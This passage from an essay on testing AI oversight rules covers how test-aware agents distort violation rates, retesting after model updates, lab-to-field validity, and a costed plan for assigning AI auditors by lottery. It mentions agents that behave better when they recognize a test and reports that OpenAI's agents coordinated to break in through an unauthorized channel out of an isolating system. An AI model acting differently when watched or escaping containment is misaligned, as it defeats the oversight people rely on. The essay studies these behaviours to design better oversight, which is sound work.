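If r is the same under two rules, the better rule still has the lower observed violation rate, although both look safer than they are. But suppose agents break rule A 10% of the time and recognize half of its tests, so the observed rate is 5%. They break rule B 12% of the time but recognize three-quarters of its tests, perhaps because its long official notices look artificial. The observed rate for B is then 3%, so B looks safer than A even though agents break it more often.

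To check whether agents recognize that they are being tested, researchers could mix test transcripts with records of real work and ask another copy of the model to tell them apart. If it can't, the tested agent probably couldn't either. Researchers could also tell some agents that the situation is a test and others that it is real, then compare their behavior. A large difference would be a warning that test results may not predict real behavior, but a small one could mean that the agents didn't believe what they were told. Knowing about monitoring is different from knowing that the situation is a test, and if the real rule includes monitoring, the test should include it too.

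### Retesting after an update

Companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can respond to the same rule differently. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. The bidder who valued the item most should have bid $90. One model bid that amount every time, while the other did so only once, with bids ranging from $75 to $100.

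The right bidder won every auction with both models because the next-highest value was only $65, so the outcomes alone would have shown no difference. But if a rival had valued the item at $80, a bid of $75 could have lost. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could invisibly change how an institution works just by switching models. Retests should therefore record agents' behavior as well as outcomes.

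A short retest can catch a change this large, but it is likely to miss rare violations. If an agent breaks no rules in n independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 runs without a violation, the rate could still be 10%, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. That many runs would be impractical with volunteers but is often affordable with AI agents.

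Some rules may need less retesting because software enforces them whatever the agent decides. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) kept the rules of a simulated settlement fixed and changed the agents living in it. They disabled parts of the original programmed agents, restarted them mid-task, gave them false information and replaced them with a language model. Productivity changed greatly, but the software enforcing the rules checked every action against its own record of the world and never accepted the same work twice or a false report that a job was finished.

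The language model reported 2,581 finished jobs, and none of the reports was false, so this treatment shows little about how well the software catches lies. In a harder test, false information led the inhabitants to attempt 5,455 impossible actions, and the software refused them all. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the rules. OpenAI's agents found an unauthorized channel in a system meant to isolate them, so a more capable model is a reason to retest the barriers too.

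### Matched populations under different rules

Törnberg proposes turning such tests into a research program. Researchers would give identical populations of agents the same tasks and resources, and change only the rules. Researchers can rarely do this with human institutions, because countries or companies with different rules also differ in their people and history.

The proposal applies seven principles from research on human institutions, mostly to AI agents that do scientific research. One principle is that anyone who benefits from a shared resource should contribute to it, so an agent might have to review other papers before publishing its own. Others include keeping reviewers independent, letting authors appeal decisions and leaving the choice of goals to people. Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses, because agents that someone can copy or replace may not care about their reputations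 the way people do.

The experiments would also test combinations of rules. For example, one population could have compulsory reviewing, another anonymous reviewing, a third both and a fourth neither. Compulsory reviewing might improve quality when reviews are signed but lead to careless work when they're anonymous. Testing each rule separately would miss this interaction, as it could have with the two Medicare auction rules.

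Törnberg would measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within the goals and limits people set. For example, coordination made OpenAI's agents more effective but also led them to break in. A single score combining useful work with safety could hide the same problem in the oversight of AI agents.

Using copies of one model makes comparisons cleaner, but the copies share the same blind spots, so the results apply mainly to that model. Researchers would need to repeat each comparison with different models and with mixed populations, as in the collusion experiment.

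The program has no experimental results yet. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of every decision. Because Törnberg designed and runs the journal, independent researchers should help test whether its rules work. They could start by planting errors in papers and comparing how many of those errors reviewers catch when reviewing is compulsory and when it is voluntary.

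## From a test result to a decision about a real institution

Before relying on a test, a regulator has to judge whether its result will hold for companies with billions of dollars at stake. The Medicare experiment, for example, correctly showed the direction of the pricing error in the field but greatly overstated its size. Economists have argued for about twenty years over how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory.

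### Why people may act differently outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching, they usually play for small sums, and they volunteered to be there. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that such differences make it risky to extend laboratory findings to other settings. Their model splits the value a person gets from an action into two parts:

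U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the value of the money the action brings, and M is its moral cost or benefit. Both depend on the action a and the stakes v. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely other people are watching.

Suppose hiding a defect earns a volunteer auditor $1 but feels as bad as losing $3, partly because the experimenter will see the choice. The volunteer would therefore report the defect. A professional who stands to gain $1 million may feel much worse about hiding a dangerous defect, but probably not a million times worse. Levitt and List expect money to matter more relative to morality as the stakes rise, though they acknowledge that it doesn't have to.

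List's study of sports-card dealers shows how much behavior can depend on the setting. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when someone could check the quality and the buyer might come back.

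A laboratory test of audit rules would therefore probably overstate auditors' honesty. The test could still rank the rules correctly if the laboratory setting raised honesty equally under all of them. But if 95% of volunteers reported defects no matter who hired them, the experiment would show almost no benefit from assigning auditors by lottery, even if a lottery made a large difference to professionals. Researchers should check in trial sessions that the temptation to hide defects is strong enough for many participants to give in. Tests on AI agents have a similar problem, because an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test.

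### Directions carry over better than sizes

The economist Colin Camerer replied that these differences affect behavior less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when a result has to apply to a particular setting. He also argued that external validity matters for experiments meant to guide policy but not for those that look for general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, reject this last point because a general principle ought to apply outside the experiment too. They argue that the two sides mostly disagree about the size of effects, whereas most experiments are designed to find only their direction.

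They use a framework by Armin Falk and James Heckman, in which an outcome Y depends on many causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N).

Suppose a test measures how the rule on who picks the auditor affects the share of defects that go unreported. For the size of the effect to carry over to a real institution, it must stay the same when other causes, such as the value of a contract, change. For the direction to carry over, the effect only has to keep the same sign. Letting developers choose their auditor, instead of assigning one by lottery, might raise the unreported share by 15 percentage points when a contract is worth $2 and by 40 points when it is worth $2 million, but the lottery would be better in both cases.

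Kessler and Vesterlund say they know of no evidence that the differences in this debate reverse the direction of an effect. But they describe two cases in which field results reversed a laboratory ranking. All-pay charity auctions, in which even the losers pay their bids, raised more money than other formats in the laboratory but less in the field, where potential donors could stay away and many did. Sealed-bid auctions raised more than Dutch auctions in the laboratory but less in a field study. A later experiment reproduced both results by changing how fast the price fell in the Dutch auctions.

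Kessler and Vesterlund blame the original experiments for leaving out something important, not the laboratory as a method. This is a fair defense of laboratories, but it doesn't help a regulator who has already adopted the wrong rule. The auction cases suggest that an experiment on AI audits should let developers refuse to take part, for instance by keeping a model for internal use, and should vary how long developers have to respond.

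Critics also often object that the participants are students. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in standard laboratory games. The professionals' behavior was closer to economic theory in only one. This counts against the idea that professionals would avoid the students' mistakes, but it doesn't show that the two groups behave alike. In an experiment that Levitt and List describe, chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting and trustworthy than students. Standard games also give professionals little chance to use what they know. An experienced auditor searching real software might find defects that students would miss.

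In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Omar Al-Ubaydli and List concluded that nobody could say much about how well laboratory results carry over to the field until researchers ran more field experiments to connect the two. List has since argued, in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), that laboratory and field experiments measure different things and that a research program needs both. A laboratory experiment isolates a cause, and a field experiment measures its effect in one real market. On this view, a smaller effect in the field doesn't show that the laboratory result was wrong.

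### Which differences matter

Whether a result holds "in the real world" is too vague a question to answer. Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, argues that researchers first have to name the specific target they want to apply the result to, then check which differences between it and the experiment would lead to a wrong conclusion. Medical researchers do this when they ask whether a drug that works in mice will work in people, since only some of the differences between mice and people change the drug's effect.

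Economists who design institutions have an advantage over medical researchers because officials can shape the real institution to resemble the one that worked in the laboratory. For this reason, Guala (2005), in *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, considers mechanism design the most favorable case for applying laboratory results. An AI regulator could use the same lottery, reporting form and payment formula as the experiment. But it couldn't make the difficulty of finding a dangerous flaw in an advanced model or the value of an auditor's career match the experiment, so researchers should concentrate on those two differences.

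### Shifting the burden of proof

An experiment can be useful in a policy dispute even if it can't predict what a rule will do. In the 1970s, US railroads lobbied for a rule that would make competing barge companies publish their rates in advance. The railroads said this would increase competition and help small barge owners. A government official who doubted the argument commissioned an experiment, which Hong and Plott (1983) reported in *Rate Filing Policies for Inland Water Transportation*.

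*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes a small laboratory market that Hong and Plott built to resemble grain shipping on the upper Mississippi and the Illinois Waterway in the fall of 1970. They matched the relative sizes of the companies, the sensitivity of supply and demand to price, and the busy season. In one treatment participants posted prices, and in the other they negotiated privately by telephone. Posting prices led to higher prices, less trade and lower efficiency, and it hurt the small sellers it was supposed to help.

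Hong and Plott claimed solid evidence only that posted prices don't necessarily work better under the conditions they tested, not that the same would happen on the Mississippi. But they said this evidence "shifts the burden of proof to the price posting advocates", who now had to name the feature of the real industry that would reverse the result. According to Plott's *Dimensions of Parallelism* (1986), the official put this challenge to the railroads in private, the railroads lobbied less, and the government never pursued the rule.

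The experimenters ran only two sessions per treatment, far too few to estimate the rule's effect on prices. Two were enough to challenge the railroads' claim because the railroads had relied on a general argument, which should also hold in a simple case. Plott says the experimenters copied the industry closely so that the railroads could not dismiss the result by pointing to some obvious difference.

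Mayo (2008), in *Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, objects to a standard that places the burden of proof entirely on people who doubt that an experiment applies. Experimenters know their design best, so it seems reasonable to expect them to test the most likely objections themselves.

The burden of proof also tends to protect whatever rules are already in place. The barge experiment gave officials a reason to leave the law alone. If regulators demanded the same kind of evidence before requiring any AI audits, developers could go without audits while researchers argued over experiments. The standard is fairer when a law already requires audits and the open question is who picks the auditor. If far more defects went unreported in a realistic experiment when developers picked the auditor, supporters of that arrangement would have to say which feature of the AI industry makes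 it safer than it looked in the experiment.

### Catastrophes too rare to observe

The worst outcomes that AI oversight is meant to prevent may never occur in a test. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about

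p = 3/n.

The rule of three limits what trials without a failure can show, as it does for retests of AI agents. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If five developers each had one audit a year and 1% of audits failed, the chance of at least one failure within ten years would be about 40%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Trials with the same group of people are not independent, so 300 rounds played by ten groups would provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

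Researchers can still study the steps that lead to a catastrophe, which are more common than catastrophes themselves. In a simple model, the probability of a catastrophe is d × m × h, where d is the chance that an AI model has a catastrophic defect, m is the chance that the auditor fails to report the defect, and h is the chance that the unreported defect causes a catastrophe. Researchers can estimate m by planting defects in an experiment. If assigning auditors by lottery cut m from 50% to 35%, it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30%, whatever the values of d and h.

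This calculation assumes that the lottery doesn't change d or h, but developers might build models more carefully when they expect a strict auditor, or less carefully when they trust the auditor to catch mistakes. It also assumes that auditors treat a rare, catastrophic defect like an ordinary planted one. An auditor who finds a defect in every second product may search harder than one who finds a defect in every thousandth. Researchers should therefore make defects scarce in some sessions, even though this gives them less data for their money.

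### Actions the designers did not foresee

A test can measure only the actions it lets participants take. In the first charity auction experiments, nobody could measure how many donors would stay away, because participants didn't have that choice.

Experimenters can respond by restricting participants less and paying them to find weaknesses. Plott helped design an auction for access to the passenger terminal at Westchester County Airport in New York. Airlines would bid for access in blocks of five arriving or five departing passengers in each 15-minute period, and they could tie bids together. The experiments were meant partly to find confusing instructions and unusual strategies that would undermine the auction. They revealed problems at every stage, and the designers rebuilt the process several times.

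Such a search can show that a rule has a loophole, but it can't prove that the rule has none. It is most valuable when the searchers include people who have looked for loopholes on behalf of companies, such as former compliance lawyers, and when their pay depends on what they find.

### A few powerful companies

The small number of leading AI developers suits laboratory experiments in one respect, because groups of five are easy to arrange. Experiments have also shown that individual participants' power can change how an institution works. Roth describes markets with five buyers and five sellers in which some traders could gain by holding back. Earlier markets with the same trading rules had consistently reached the competitive price, but four of these seven markets did not, including all three with experienced participants.

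A large AI company gets much of its power from outside any audit. It can sue the regulator, threaten to withdraw a product or move its research abroad. Experimenters can let participants pay to make some of these moves, for example $5 to delay an audit by three rounds. They would have to guess the price, so they should try several.

Statistics based on many small companies may also be a poor guide to five large ones. A rule that works for 90% of developers is not a success if the other 10% include the one with the most dangerous model. Experimenters should therefore report results for the worst-performing groups as well as the average. They could also invite staff from the leading developers to take part, although those companies might want to influence the result.

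### Regulators who can be lobbied

Most experiments assume that the regulator will apply the rules as written. In practice, companies may pressure the regulator before and after it adopts the rules, and may use the experiments to do so. In a 1980s antitrust case, the US government argued that certain contract terms kept the price of lead additives for gasoline high. Plott and a colleague found in laboratory experiments that the terms could raise prices substantially. In one variation, where the terms were weakly enforced, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Plott recalls that a defense lawyer later asked whether that variation wasn't the best match for the real industry.

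Government agencies can be just as selective. After the airport committee experiments of 1979, the Federal Aviation Administration opposed a market in landing slots. By Plott's account, it paid another group for experiments it hoped would contradict the first ones, but the new experiments were too complicated to support any conclusion. Plott was a party to the dispute, so this is only his side.

Researchers can make such tactics harder by agreeing on the design with both supporters and opponents of a rule before anyone sees the data. They can also include lobbying in the experiment. If an agency assigns auditors by lottery, developers will care about who is on the list of eligible auditors. In one treatment, a participant could play the official who draws up the list, and developers could offer the official a well-paid job in a later round. This would show whether the lottery still helps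 when developers can influence the list, though not how much influence real companies would have.

### Learning over years

Laboratory sessions usually last an hour or two, but companies operate under a rule for years. In an experiment by Dan Alger that Roth describes, two sellers posted prices to simulated buyers, and each market continued until profits had stayed the same for at least five periods or had settled into a cycle. Prices typically fell to near the competitive level at first, as in earlier experiments, but later rose to near the monopoly level as the sellers learned to signal that they were willing to cooperate. If Alger had stopped after the usual number of periods, the markets would have looked competitive.

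Developers and auditors could learn to cooperate in the same way. An auditor might overlook a minor defect, the developer might renew the contract, and over several years both might become bolder. To look for this, experimenters can run longer sessions, invite the same people back for several weeks, or give new participants the records of earlier groups. Alger's method of waiting for behavior to settle is better than choosing a number of rounds for convenience. But AI models and laws may change so quickly that real behavior never settles, so the early rounds are worth studying too.

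### A staged test of who should pick the auditor

Different kinds of test have different weaknesses, so a regulator could use several in sequence. In *Experimental and behavioral economics to inform agri-environmental programs and policies*, Palm-Forster and Messer (2021) describe four stages of testing for farm policy: laboratory experiments with students, experiments with people outside universities, field experiments that could affect real farms, and randomized trials. They don't think every project needs all four.

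The following illustrative plan, which nobody has carried out, compares letting developers choose their auditors with assigning auditors by lottery. The main measure is the share of serious planted defects that reach release unreported. It includes both defects that auditors hide and defects they miss, because a lottery might reduce hiding but also make auditors search less.

| Stage | Who makes the decisions | Result that would stop adoption of the lottery |
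|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Programmed and language-model participants | No version of the lottery beats developers' choice under most models of behavior |
| Laboratory | Paid volunteers | The share of unreported defects rises, or falls by less than about 10 percentage points |
| Professionals | Working auditors, plus a team paid to exploit the rules | The share is at least 25 points higher under the lottery, or the team finds a loophole that nobody can close |
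| Field pilot | Real developers and auditors | Assigned auditors miss many more planted defects, or too few qualified auditors are free of ties to developers |

The simulations would compare dozens of variants that differ in features such as fees, chances of detection and limits on how often an auditor can audit the same client. The researchers would use the rankings only for screening, as with simulated bidders, and then test the best two or three variants and one low-ranked variant in the laboratory.

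In the laboratory, each group would have two developers and three auditors. The payoffs could follow the earlier audit example, with $1 standing for $1 million and a 3% chance of getting caught. Hiding a defect would then pay on average, so letting developers choose their auditor would create a real temptation. Auditors would search actual documents or software for defects. The rules would differ only in who picks the auditor, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together.

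### How many groups it would take

The number of groups depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose 50% of serious defects go unreported under developers' choice, and the regulator would want the lottery if it cut this to 35%. With one result from each group, the number of groups per treatment is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.35. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size (80% power). The result is about 167 groups per treatment, or 334 groups and 1,670 people for the two treatments. Paying each person $36, the average that volunteers earned in the 2007 package-bidding experiment, would cost about $60,000. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 groups per treatment.

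Using several audits from each group would reduce the number of groups needed, but the audits would not count as fully independent because people in the same group influence one another. If each group supplies k audits and the correlation between their results is r, the required number of audits rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With ten audits per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The researchers would then need about 62 groups per treatment, compared with 167 using one audit per group and 17 if all ten audits were independent. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, 167 groups is the safer plan.

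Even then, the test would measure the size of the effect only roughly. An observed fall of 15 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points, and this interval doesn't account for the experimenters' choice of design. List cites a study by Huber and colleagues that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs for testing whether competition affects moral behavior. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. With the same ratio here, the interval would nearly double in width and include a rise of 5 points. Dividing the groups among four versions of the game would narrow it to a fall of between 2 and 28 points, so a regulator should prefer several smaller experiments with different designs to one large experiment.

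The stage with professionals would be much smaller, because working auditors are scarce and expensive. With 30 groups per treatment, the researchers could reliably detect only a fall from 50% to about 18% or lower. They should use this stage to look for a large reversal and for loopholes, and should not treat a small difference as a failure to confirm the laboratory result.

### Deciding in advance what would count

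Researchers who choose their measures after seeing the data can usually find one that favors the rule they like. If the lottery left the number of unreported defects unchanged but made reports longer, its supporters could present longer reports as a success. Palm-Forster and Messer recommend registering the design and analysis beforehand and calculating the sample size needed. The registration for this test should also cover the rules for excluding participants and secondary measures such as false accusations, search time and the cost of each audit.

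It should also include the results that would stop adoption. Such a result wouldn't necessarily mean that the lottery is a bad idea. With 80% power, the experiment would miss a real 15-point improvement one time in five, so supporters could reasonably ask for a second experiment, but they could not adopt the lottery based on the first. The regulator would also need a rule for what to do after a good laboratory result, because that result would justify only the next stage.

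A field pilot could take place in 2027, before the Illinois audits begin. Five developers might each divide their safety systems into eight parts, and a lottery would decide which 20 of the 40 parts got an assigned auditor. With the developers' permission, researchers would plant harmless defects in test copies of the systems. Forty audits are far too few to detect the 15-point fall, but the pilot could show how long developers take to give an unfamiliar auditor access, what the audits cost, and whether two competent auditors agree on what counts as a defect.

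The pilot must also not leave the public less protected. A second auditor could check every part, but this would give the first auditor another reason to be honest, because hidden defects would be more likely to come to light. The pilot would then understate the difference between the two rules. Checking a random sample without warning, as the Gujarat researchers did, would be a reasonable compromise.

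### What regulatory sandboxes test

Under the European Union's AI Act, national authorities already have a legal framework for setting up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test innovative AI systems under official supervision for a limited time before selling them. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that a company agrees on a plan with the authority and can later use the records to help show that it complies with the Act. If the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it doesn't have to pay administrative fines for violations during the test, but it remains liable for harm to third parties.

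Member states had until August 2026 to set up their sandboxes. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to extend the deadline to August 2027. Only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox at the time. The same package would let the EU's AI Office run an additional, EU-wide sandbox.

These sandboxes mostly test products. An authority might learn that a hiring system treats some applicants unfairly, but it wouldn't learn whether a different audit rule would have revealed this sooner, because there is no comparison group under another rule. Protection from fines also removes one of the main incentives behind an oversight rule, so companies that share their problems openly in a sandbox may hide them once they can be fined.

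*Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) similarly distinguishes a policy experiment, which tries a new rule for a limited time, from a sandbox, which tries a new product while relaxing existing rules. It proposes combining the two in a policy product trial, in which the government tests new products and new rules together and companies have to share their data. This would come closer to a pretest, but changing the product and the rule at once would make it hard to tell which caused a result, unless some companies tried the same kind of product under the old rule.

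The evidence in favor of sandboxes is also more about companies than rules. Brennen and Perault cite a study of the UK's sandbox for financial technology, which found that participants raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. Investors may have found supervised companies more trustworthy, but the figure doesn't show whether customers were safer. Critics worry that a sandbox can make a risky product look officially approved. American sandboxes have struggled to attract companies. People affected by a trial also often have no practical way to give or refuse consent.

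An authority could use a sandbox to test oversight by first accepting companies and then drawing lots to decide which of them choose their own auditors. It would have to keep some penalty for hiding defects, or the test would leave out the temptation it is meant to measure. Reaching 334 companies would require about 12 from every member state. Most would probably be much smaller than the leading AI developers, so the results would apply more directly to ordinary AI products than to the most advanced models.
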